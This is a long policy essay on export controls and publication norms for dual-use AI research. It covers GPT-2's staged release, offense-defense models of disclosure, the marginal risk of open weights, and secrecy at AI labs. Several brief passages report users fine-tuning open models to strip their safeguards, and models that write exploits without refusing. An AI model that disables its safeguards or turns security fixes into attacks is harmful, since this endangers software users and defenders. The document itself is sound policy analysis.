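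States now adopt controls both through the Wassenaar Arrangement and outside it. In December 2025 its members agreed to useful but uncontroversial changes, updating entries on lasers, cameras and parachutes and removing some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a review of 2025 by the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, found that the Russian veto had led a growing number of states, and the EU, to adopt controls first discussed inside the arrangement. Members can therefore still draft technical language there, even when they cannot adopt it together.

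The EU solved its legal problem by reading its existing powers more broadly. The European Commission (2025) stated that its authority to amend the common list extended to items that EU states had committed to control as Wassenaar members but that the arrangement had not yet listed. It published the first list to include such items in November 2025 (University of Liège, 2025). The next update adds some advanced computing chips, and equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in advanced chipmaking, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). It takes effect on 20 November 2026, according to AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide from a customs software company.

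Individual EU states can still add their own controls. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that states notify the Commission of their national lists, and that another member state may then require a licence for the listed items. A small country can therefore use another's technical work without waiting for all 27 governments to agree.

The Wassenaar members are due to meet again in Vienna in December 2026. Neither their lists nor the plurilateral lists have a general entry for AI research.

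### Drafting a control that spares research

The 2013 negotiators defined intrusion software by how it works, but attackers and defenders use the same techniques. The negotiators wanted to prevent people from secretly taking data from someone's device without consent. A definition based on that act would have excluded most vulnerability research. The 2017 exemptions moved in this direction by considering who receives the information and why.

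Governments could easily repeat the mistake with an AI control. A control on "technology for developing models that find software flaws" would cover the people who use such models to repair software. The existing entry covers software specially designed to generate intrusion software, so a model trained only to write exploits might qualify, while a general model that wrote better ones probably would not. If the developer posted the specialised model's weights openly, the public-domain exemption would apply.

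The drawback of tests based on purpose is that a spyware company can describe its product as a tool for testing security. To address this, the 2017 text preserves governments' right to check that people who use the exemptions comply with the control. These checks take staff and technical knowledge, but they burden researchers less than requiring a licence for every message.

Governments could also have learned about the problem before they agreed on the text. The United States did not ask about vulnerability research until 17 months after the members had adopted the control, when changing it required the consent of 41 governments. Consultation does let companies try to weaken a rule that would cost them sales, and some of the loudest critics in 2015 sold security products. But good information about a field can help officials design suitable rules, as it did with the licensing of quantum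 researchers. Without it, they may impose stricter ones, as they did for metal printing.

Even well-informed drafters will make mistakes about a technology that is changing quickly. The intrusion software text had no expiry date or scheduled review, so it stayed in force until every member agreed to amend it. The corrected version then took more than four years to reach American law. A control on AI research could lapse after a year or two unless governments renewed it. If renewal required consensus, a single objecting state could end a useful control, but a plurilateral group could renew it among the states that still wanted it.

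## GPT-2 and whether publishing helps attackers or defenders

AI's first large dispute over publication began in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 and declined to release it in full, for fear that people would misuse it. Unlike the hacking-software rules, which governments wrote, this was a laboratory's restriction on its own work. Other researchers soon copied the model, and the argument over OpenAI's decision led two researchers at Oxford to work out when publishing risky research helps defenders more than attackers. GPT-2 was far weaker than today's models, so its history is weak evidence about the dangers of releasing a model now.

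### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Given a prompt, the model could continue for several paragraphs in fairly coherent prose. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019), and released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the training code, the dataset and the weights of the full 1.5-billion-parameter model because it feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing emails.

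The company admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right.

OpenAI had no release schedule in February beyond a promise to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May, MIT Technology Review reported, it moved to a "staged release" of larger and larger versions.

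| Release in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | The full model was too easy to misuse |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | The text was only slightly more convincing than the previous version's, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

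Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with selected research partners. Researchers at Cornell University found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, against 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute fine-tuned the model, training it further on chosen examples, and got it to produce white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist propaganda. OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but in August it had estimated that a working detection system would need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate.

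When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it said it had seen some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no actual cases, though it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of known cases doesn't settle whether the delay was worthwhile, because OpenAI would have found none if the model was harmless, if the delay had worked, or if misuse had gone unnoticed.

### Two students copy the model

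Before OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, two master's students at Brown University trained and published their own version. *OpenGPT-2* (Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues) puts the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing and notes that the students had no previous experience with language models. The students wanted to show that withholding the weights was futile because so many other people could also replicate the model.

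The students adapted the code of Grover, a similar model that a University of Washington team had already published, and reused most of its settings. OpenAI's restriction therefore failed partly because another laboratory had different rules on publication. The students also had to rebuild the dataset, guessing at some of OpenAI's methods. Other researchers found their substitute useful for years, and in 2023 it still had close to 500,000 downloads a month, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023).

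### What critics and defenders said

Academic language researchers mostly disliked the decision. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, summarised their complaints that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract press coverage.

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, took the danger more seriously. In The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, he distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. Knowing about a nuclear weapon doesn't protect anyone from it, but a fake photograph loses most of its power to deceive once people know how easily photographs can be faked. Zhang thought the same would happen with fake text. He also warned that other laboratories would copy OpenAI and stop sharing their work. If a delay was necessary,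 he wanted OpenAI to commit to a release date.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of public support for a cause. Short comments don't need to be coherent over several paragraphs, and GPT-2 could produce any number of different ones. Readers who knew this would still have no good way to respond, short of giving up anonymous discussion or trusting only people they knew. Zelikman expected someone to replicate the model within a few months, and conceded that the governments and large companies with most to gain from it could build their own. He still thought OpenAI should withhold the full model to give lawmakers a chance to act. He did not favour a fixed delay, because he doubted that lawmakers and AI researchers would deal with the implications within any set period.

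Grover's developers had trained it to write fake news so that they could learn to detect it. Rowan Zellers, one of the developers, argued in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* that a serious propagandist could easily afford the $35,000 it cost to train, while people building defences needed the weights. His team published the smaller versions and gave the largest to more than 30 research teams after checking each applicant. This vetted access worked well enough for a university project, but Zellers found it slow and was uneasy that his team had made up the rules by itself.

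### The framework of Shevlane and Dafoe

Both sides of this argument drew comparisons with computer security. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the term for warning a software maker about a flaw before telling the public. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students, objected that software makers often get only about a month's warning. In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) thought neither side had shown that the comparison applied to AI.

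They asked whether publishing a piece of research will, on balance, increase or reduce the harm from its misuse. They left out accidents and the other benefits of open science, so research could fail their test and still be worth publishing.

How much attackers gain from a publication depends partly on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, either by discovering it independently or by getting it from other attackers. Researchers often justify publishing by saying that another laboratory is about to publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this excuse because every laboratory could use it. They want researchers to decide whether to publish as if they were choosing a rule for the whole field.

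Attackers must also be able to understand and apply what they read. Some never see the research or can't follow it, and others understand it but lack the money or additional knowledge to use it. Attackers can also benefit from defensive work, for instance by studying a detector to learn how to evade it.

Publication most helps people who have enough skill to use a result but not enough to discover it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone", and where it falls depends on what researchers release. An original insight may help even a strong laboratory that would not have thought of it. Code mostly helps less skilled people, because experts could rewrite it from the paper. Weights help people who can't afford to train the model.

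Defenders also gain little from knowledge they already had or can't use. A warning adds nothing if the misuse is obvious, but may be very valuable if it identifies one hidden flaw among thousands. For the knowledge to help defenders, somebody also has to work on a solution, an effective solution has to be possible, and it has to reach the people at risk. Reaching them is easier with a website, which a company can fix for all its users at once, than with a flaw in door locks, which requires every building owner to act.

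### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a laboratory discovers a method of attack that 10 criminal groups already know. Each group causes $1 million of damage a month when every target is vulnerable, and proportionately less as targets become protected. If the laboratory publishes, 40 groups will know the method. If it does not, defenders stay unaware and every target remains vulnerable all year.

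The damage over a year is:

*damage = number of groups × $1 million × months of full exposure*

A month in which 20 per cent of targets are vulnerable counts as 0.2 months of full exposure. Suppose a patch protects 80 per cent of targets after one month and 95 per cent after two. The year's exposure is then 1 + 0.2 + (10 × 0.05) = 1.7 months. If no patch is possible, exposure is 12 months. In the last column of the table, the laboratory warns defenders privately a month before publishing.

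| | Say nothing | Publish at once | Warn defenders, then publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patch spreads quickly | $120 million | $68 million | $38 million |
| No patch exists | $120 million | $480 million | $450 million |

The same disclosure cuts the damage by almost half when a patch spreads quickly, but quadruples it when there is no patch. Publishing quadruples the number of attackers, so it reduces harm only if it cuts exposure to less than a quarter of the year (three months). A private warning is very useful if defenders can fix the problem before publication; otherwise it only postpones the harm.

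The result also depends on what attackers would have learned anyway. If all 40 groups would soon have found the method on their own, withholding it would also lead to about $480 million of damage, so publishing would add no damage even without a patch. The Brown students made this argument about GPT-2.

### Why software flaws are a poor guide

Software flaws resemble the top row of the table. A programmer can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a good chance of finding the flaw themselves. The case for disclosure is therefore strong once the software maker has had time to prepare, which is why the 2017 Wassenaar exemptions protect researchers who report flaws.

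Other fields are closer to the bottom row. In 2003 a computer security researcher published how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's whole system of locks. Publishing uranium enrichment research in the 1960s would have helped countries build bombs without making anyone safer from them, because a centrifuge design doesn't help people build shelters.

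Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse often exploits social habits, which are hard to patch. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive's voice on the telephone. They exploited the habit of recognising each other by voice, which people don't want to give up. Software that detects fake voices might help, but it could mean monitoring private calls and would sometimes flag real voices as fake. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a detector. Grover's developers found that articles that got past their detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless they retrained it on many of those articles.

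They also doubted that defenders needed published research as much as attackers did. The defenders are often large technology companies such as Facebook, whose own AI researchers could have made the same discovery. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make security worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than in computer security.

Researchers were advised to judge a whole line of research, not only a single paper. Some people, for example, had dismissed the danger of GPT-2 because its output was hard to steer, but within months Grover and a model from the software company Salesforce could produce the text a user wanted from a headline or a similar instruction.

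Their argument fits fake voices and fake news better than it fits AI models used to find software flaws, because defenders can patch software. But unlike a single published flaw, a published model lets attackers keep looking for new flaws after the software maker repairs the known ones. Defenders benefit if they run the model on their own software first and install the repairs before attackers find the same flaws.

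### The marginal-risk argument

By 2023 the dispute had moved to the weights of much stronger models. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) warned of disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure, and considered alternatives to releasing the weights openly. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) replied that critics should measure marginal risk, the harm an open model adds to what is already possible, and that most such warnings had not made this comparison. For example, an open model can explain facts about dangerous viruses, but so can Wikipedia.

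They proposed six steps for assessing a particular misuse:

1. Describe the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Establish how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the harm.
5. Judge how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

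When they checked seven earlier studies against these steps, they found six incomplete. They also applied the steps to two kinds of misuse. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used other automated tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and there was no evidence that criminals had succeeded with an open model. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Image-editing programs had long made such pictures possible, but someone could now fine-tune an open model to depict a particular person and pass it on to people with no skill, and there were already victims.

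Those images are the clearest evidence that openly published weights have helped people do harm. Withholding weights came too late in this case, because the models run on an ordinary laptop and are already widely available. Kapoor and colleagues recommended acting against the adapted versions of the models and the websites that spread the images.

Some of the same researchers made a similar point about phishing in the 2024 article described by Princeton Engineering. A criminal who writes a convincing email still has to get past the protections in email services, browsers and operating systems, so improving those does more good than restricting models that write well.

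As its authors acknowledged, the argument doesn't weigh the benefits of releasing a model against the risks, and it can't cover dangers that nobody has thought of. Several of them worked for organisations that release or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which gave them an interest in the outcome, but their request for evidence was still reasonable.

### Small increases and irreversible releases

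A developer who compares a new model with the latest existing ones will nearly always find only a small difference. But if each release raises the total risk by a seemingly negligible 5 per cent, 14 releases nearly double it. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which the UK government coordinated, compared this to a frog in slowly heated water. It recommended first setting a fixed limit on tolerable risk, then measuring each increase against it. For a similar reason, Shevlane and Dafoe had rejected the argument that "someone else will publish it".

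The other reply is that nobody can recall released weights, so a developer who underestimates the marginal risk can't correct the mistake. This is a reason to demand a wider margin of safety before release.

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) accept both replies in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, but still use marginal risk as one of their tests. They recommend treating an open model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, and testing the open model after trying to remove its safeguards. Their view deserves some credence because three contributors work for Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its models.

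### Biological evidence from 2025 and 2026

Kapoor and colleagues cited two 2024 studies in which language models gave people little more access to information for a biological attack than the internet did. Models have since become much better at practical laboratory questions. Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on the kind of troubleshooting that biologists usually learn by working in a lab. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model. The best models in the test were within five points of human experts' estimated score.

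Open models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well, so gpt-oss-120b added little risk on this test. But the next developer can make the same argument about its own model by pointing to gpt-oss-120b. Together, these companies have made near-expert advice available to download, which weakens both the comparison with Wikipedia and the Corson panel's 1982 assumption that practical know-how passes mainly from person to person.

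Building a weapon takes equipment, materials and organisation, so a high score on a test is far from enough. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could make them and reported that they did not reach high capability thresholds.

Safeguards on open models remain weak. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Tse and colleagues think the most durable protection is to remove dangerous material from the training data, because a user can't reactivate knowledge the model never learned. But a user can still supply the missing material in a prompt.

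In February 2026, *Beyond the Binary* noted that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. That warning goes a little too far, because years of heavy use without a catastrophe are some evidence of safety, though mostly for models weaker than the ones people can download now.

### Cyber evidence from 2026

Open models are catching up with closed ones in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The Decoder reported that open models are also much cheaper to run.

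AISI and its American counterpart later tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder, it was well behind the leading American models but better than any earlier open model, and it helped with exploit writing and offensive operations without refusing. This makes part of Kapoor and colleagues' 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in searches for software flaws out of date. They had assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that stronger models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defence.

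These tests measure what a model can do, so they don't show how many attacks open models have caused. Closed models are also an imperfect baseline, because their safeguards sometimes fail and a company often can't tell whether a customer looking for flaws means to repair them or exploit them. But a company can watch its customers and ban those it catches misusing the model, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

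The gap gives defenders a head start of about four to seven months, if they have access to the best closed models and use them to find and repair flaws. Z.ai tried to give defenders similar time with its next model, GLM-5.3. It first let vetted security partners evaluate the full model, then offered it more widely through an online service, and published the weights last. OpenAI had instead staged GPT-2 by size, giving everyone the weaker versions first. In the worked example, an early warning cut the damage from publishing by about 44 per cent when a patch was possible, but by only about 6 per cent when it was not. Hospitals and small companies that install updates late, or can't install them at all, will gain much less from the head start.

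## AI companies publish less while Chinese laboratories publish openly

In 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 but published a paper that described roughly how to build it. Since 2023 OpenAI and other leading Western companies have also withheld much of the information about how they build their models, mostly so that competitors can't use it. Chinese companies have meanwhile published the weights of many of their best models, along with papers on how they trained them. Comparing the two approaches gives some evidence of how long a method stays secret and what outsiders lose in the meantime.

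### How Western companies cut back

OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, gave the model's exam results but not its size, architecture, training data or training method. OpenAI cited both competition and safety as reasons for withholding these details. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and hid the raw reasoning from users, again citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons.

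Google DeepMind, long known for its published research, also tightened its rules. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had introduced tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*). The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, 2025, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*). Researchers found it harder to publish work that exposed weaknesses in products or revealed commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said it remained committed to publishing.

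The embargo was meant to stop competitors from benefiting, and reviewers accordingly select papers by their value to rivals. A security reviewer would instead select papers by the harm a reader could do with them, and would use the delay to warn people who could prepare defences. Commercial secrecy may still keep a useful method from a hostile government, but it also hides harmless work and product flaws that users need to know about.

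Google had reason to regret publishing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. It patented parts of the design, but "nobody pays Google for it", as the AI ethicist Mohamed Abdalla says in a Chinese newspaper article (许, 2026). *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文* ("More than half of AI start-ups have never published a research paper") reports a study by John Ioannidis of Stanford University, who looked for papers from all 317 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion that had existed between 1998 and 2025. He counted only papers with a company researcher as first or corresponding author, and found 2,077. More than half of the companies had none. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees, but only eight had published five or more such papers.

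These counts cover the whole period together, so they can't show a decline. They also omit established companies such as Google, and the blog posts and technical reports in which start-ups now release much of their research. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, thinks where research is published matters less than whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check its results. The GPT-4 report would not meet that standard even if it had appeared in a journal.

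Secrecy may also have made it harder for DeepMind to recruit. Zeki Data, a company that tracks AI staff, found that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires in Europe, the Middle East and Africa fell from 49 per cent in 2022–23 to 18.6 per cent in 2025–26. Zeki's researchers think the publication rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. But 39 per cent of the people who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic or OpenAI, which also keep their main training methods secret. Pay and DeepMind's shift towards products probably explain more of the losses than secrecy does.

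Security became a more prominent reason for secrecy in 2026. In April, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit software flaws, to a small group of organisations. In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that staff at both companies doubted whether their strongest internal models could ever be released safely. These concerns are about access to finished models, whereas most of the secrecy about training methods began earlier and has a commercial explanation.

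### What Chinese companies publish

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, lists 18 key open-weight releases. All four from 2023 came from Meta or the French company Mistral. Nine of the ten from 2025 and 2026 came from Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Alibaba, MiniMax, Moonshot AI and Z.ai), and the other was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Western companies still publish weights. *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes early 2026 releases that include models from Arcee AI in the United States and Cohere in Canada.

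Publishing weights reveals only part of how a company built a model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the training-data information required by the standard definition of open-source AI. Outsiders therefore can't rebuild these models from scratch, although the companies' papers provide some of the missing information.

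DeepSeek's R1 paper shows how quickly others can use published methods. On 20 January 2025 the company released the model's weights and explained how it had trained the model to reason. The model attempted problems whose answers a computer could check, and the training reinforced whatever reasoning had led to correct answers. Within a week, researchers at Berkeley had reproduced the main effect in a small model that played an arithmetic game, using about $30 of computing. Hugging Face set out to rebuild what DeepSeek had left out, including the training data. In May, about four months after R1's release, it released a small model that roughly matched one of the small models DeepSeek had published alongside R1.

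OpenAI had not published its method for o1, but its announcement gave DeepSeek a useful hint by revealing that the approach worked and that it relied on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculates that DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after the first closed model with an equal or better score, which is exactly how long o1-preview had been out.

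Chinese companies also build on open American work. In late 2024 Keller Jordan, an American researcher, published Muon, a more efficient way of adjusting a model's weights during training. In February 2025 Moonshot published a paper on using Muon for larger models, and in July it described the modified version it had used to train Kimi K2. Z.ai used Muon for GLM-4.5, released the same month. If Jordan had kept Muon secret, Chinese companies might have had to wait for it, but American companies could not have read Moonshot's improvements to it.

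This openness may not last. *Model Panic*, an essay from the American free-market think tank R Street, says Beijing appears to be considering limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models. China has required export licences for some recommendation algorithms since 2020. It has also restricted people's travel more than the publication of papers. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, and The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. Such limits keep practical know-how in China even though papers are still published abroad. Moonshot was still publishing weights in November 2026, when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro.

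Middle powers would quickly notice if Beijing changed its policy on open releases. A Canadian or Dutch university that wants to examine a model close to the frontier now depends largely on Chinese weights. Amazon released the weights of Ergo, an American alternative, on 1 December 2026, but Ergo is further from the frontier than the Chinese models. Switzerland has a public alternative, a national model that a consortium trained on public supercomputers. According to Mozilla, the consortium released the model's weights, data and training code.

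### The case for guarding methods

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for secrecy in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He expected AI to become decisive in military competition and feared that China would obtain American companies' methods long before it needed to steal their finished models.

Aschenbrenner attributed AI progress mainly to larger computers and better methods. He estimated that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about 3.2 (half an order of magnitude) each year. If American companies could keep several years of such improvements to themselves, the advantage might equal having 10 to 100 times as much computing power. He thought export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese laboratories' computing costs. He therefore saw little sense in the United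 States accepting the drawbacks of those controls while leaking methods worth as much as the controls themselves.

Methods are also easy to steal, since a researcher can explain one in conversation. Aschenbrenner said thousands of people had access to the most important secrets with almost no background checks. He described a Google employee who, prosecutors said, copied AI code into a note-taking program, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. But he believed companies could protect their secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people need the full details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms such as Jane Street keep secrets that are just as easy to explain.

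Aschenbrenner wanted companies to vet and monitor those people, and eventually to work under government security clearances. He argued that a lead of one or two years would give a careful developer time to make powerful AI safe, while a lead of one or two months would force it to race. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise urges Washington to treat the companies' security as a national responsibility.

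Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who found in 1940 that graphite could serve in a nuclear reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurement. In Germany, Walther Bothe got the same measurement wrong and concluded that graphite was unsuitable. The German project had no published figure to check his against and turned to heavy water, a choice Aschenbrenner thinks doomed it. The historian Mark Walker has argued that German officials learned from another physicist that impurities explained the error, and chose heavy water because pure graphite was too expensive. Even on Aschenbrenner's account, secrecy worked because very few teams could make the measurement and the German team made a mistake, whereas far more laboratories can look for a better way to train an AI model.

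### How long a secret protects a lead

On Aschenbrenner's own estimate of progress, the advantage from secret methods depends on how far ahead the leader stays:

*advantage in computing power = 10^(0.5 × years of lead)*

A two-year lead gives a tenfold advantage, and a four-year lead gives a hundredfold advantage. Aschenbrenner expected other improvements to models to bring further gains, so shorter leads would give the same advantages.

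A secret method protects a lead only until someone leaks it, steals it or discovers it independently, whichever happens first. Suppose that each of these happens at a constant rate, as in Commey's model of withheld AI. The rates then add up:

*average life of a secret in years = 1 ÷ (leak rate + theft rate + rediscovery rate)*

The table assumes that a leak alone would take two years on average, as would a theft alone, so both rates are 0.5 per year. The last column converts each lead into computing power. All these rates are illustrative.

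| Average time to independent rediscovery | Life of the secret with leaks and theft | Life with perfect security | Advantage, without and with perfect security |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3 months | 4 months | 1.3 and 1.5 times |
| 1 year | 6 months | 1 year | 1.8 and 3.2 times |
| 4 years | About 10 months | 4 years | 2.5 and 100 times |

Perfect security adds only a month to a lead if rivals rediscover methods quickly, but more than three years if they do so slowly. Scher reports that many innovations need little computing power, which suggests that rivals can rediscover them quickly. Methods whose benefits appear only in very large training runs may stay secret longer, particularly from a rival short of chips. A company would protect its lead better by closely guarding a few of these methods than by ending publication in general.

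Strict security also slows research. Aschenbrenner argued that progress at 90 per cent speed, with the results kept at home, is better than full-speed progress that rivals steal at once. This is right if rivals do steal everything at once. But a laboratory slowed by 10 per cent loses about 1.2 months of progress every year. If rivals need only four months to rediscover a method, the laboratory gains one month, which is less than it loses in the first year. If they need a year, it gains six months, which the slowdown would take five years to cancel.

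### What the gap between open and closed models measures

By late 2026 several groups had measured how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones.

| Who measured it | What they compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall score, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Overall score, Amazon's Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Average overall gap since January | 4 months |
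| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task a model can finish | About 4.4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

The May figure comes from *Open-weight models*, a page of findings by the research group Epoch AI. The group's cybersecurity figure, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is close to the four to seven months that AISI found. However, Mantell and Stewart (2026) caution in *The Epoch Brief* that some models' scores rest on only a few tests.

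If secret methods explained the entire gap, Aschenbrenner's formula would make them equivalent to about 1.3 times the computing power overall, and 1.8 to 2 times in cybersecurity. These results are far below his figure of 10 to 100 times, but they don't refute him, because he predicted that American companies would lose their lead unless they improved their security. A short gap could mean that China stole or bought the methods, that its researchers found them independently, or that they trained their models on closed models' answers. The size of the gap isn't enough to tell which of these happened, and better security would help only against theft and leaks.

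Secrecy may also explain less of the gap than it appears to. A company that learned every rival's methods on the day of discovery would still need chips, money and months of training to catch up. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed companies may also pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users. A rival that knows the method may still lack the customers to provide that feedback. The article also suggests that money will decide the long-term race more than ability.

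Estimates of the gap also depend on the dates used. Raschka counts from the first public release of a closed model with a similar score, but points out that companies may have reached that score privately much earlier. Mills's report that OpenAI and Anthropic hold stronger unreleased models supports this concern. The estimates also vary with the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. The gap also doesn't measure China's position, since some open models are American and Chinese companies may have better models that they haven't released.

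Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind the closed frontier in July 2024, and Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days behind in November 2026. Closed companies became more secretive about their methods over that period, but the gap did not visibly widen. Chinese companies also became much more capable, so the secrecy may have stopped the gap from closing.

A better test would compare similar methods, one published and one withheld, and the closest example is R1 and o1. OpenAI withheld its method for o1, and an open model matched the result about four months later. The Berkeley group reproduced the core of DeepSeek's published method for R1 within a week, but only in a small model, whereas DeepSeek had trained a large one. The difference between four months and one week therefore overstates how much OpenAI's secrecy delayed others.

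Capabilities can also spread without the original method or model. According to R Street, the security firms Vidoc and Aisle got comparable results from older open models within weeks of Anthropic restricting Mythos. Aisle ran many of these models in parallel and described them as "a thousand adequate detectives searching everywhere". R Street concludes that governments and companies can restrict a particular model but not a capability. This is somewhat overstated, because the firms searched the same programs in which Anthropic had already reported flaws, so they knew there was something to find.

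AI models several months behind the frontier can still be used to do serious harm. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but had not yet sent them to users. Defenders who rely on open models being six months behind have to install fixes within six months.

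### What outside safety researchers lose

To check whether AI models are as safe as their developers believe, independent researchers need information that companies regard as commercially valuable. For example, a model's written reasoning is weaker evidence of its intentions if the company trained it to write reasoning that looks good, and outsiders can't judge this without knowing how the model was trained. A high score on a safety test may likewise mean little if the test questions were in the training data.

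AI companies have been late to publish even basic safety documents. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's tests and limits, and had still not published one in early April. OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks after releasing the tool, and critics found Meta's report on Llama 4 too short. The companies had voluntarily promised governments that they would publish such reports. The reports can omit the details of training methods, so protecting algorithmic secrets is a poor reason for delaying them.

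Supporters of secrecy reply that a company can publish its safety findings and withhold the rest. It can usually describe a failure, the test that revealed it and the remedy without revealing how it trained the model, and other developers would benefit from all three. This works for many findings, and companies already publish many of them. It works less well when a safety method also makes models more capable. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide a model's training, partly as safety research. It later helped turn language models into commercial chatbots. A reviewer in 2017 could have argued either for sharing it as a safety method or for withholding it as a valuable technique.

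The company also chooses which findings to publish, and it has an interest in omitting embarrassing ones. DeepMind's researchers reported the most difficulty publishing those. Outside evaluators could correct this bias if they were free to publish. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be free to report their main conclusions unedited, and OpenAI made a similar promise days later. But *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reported that until at least 5 October both companies had wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared exposing trade secrets. They were especially worried that reviewers working inside their offices might later take secrets to a rival.

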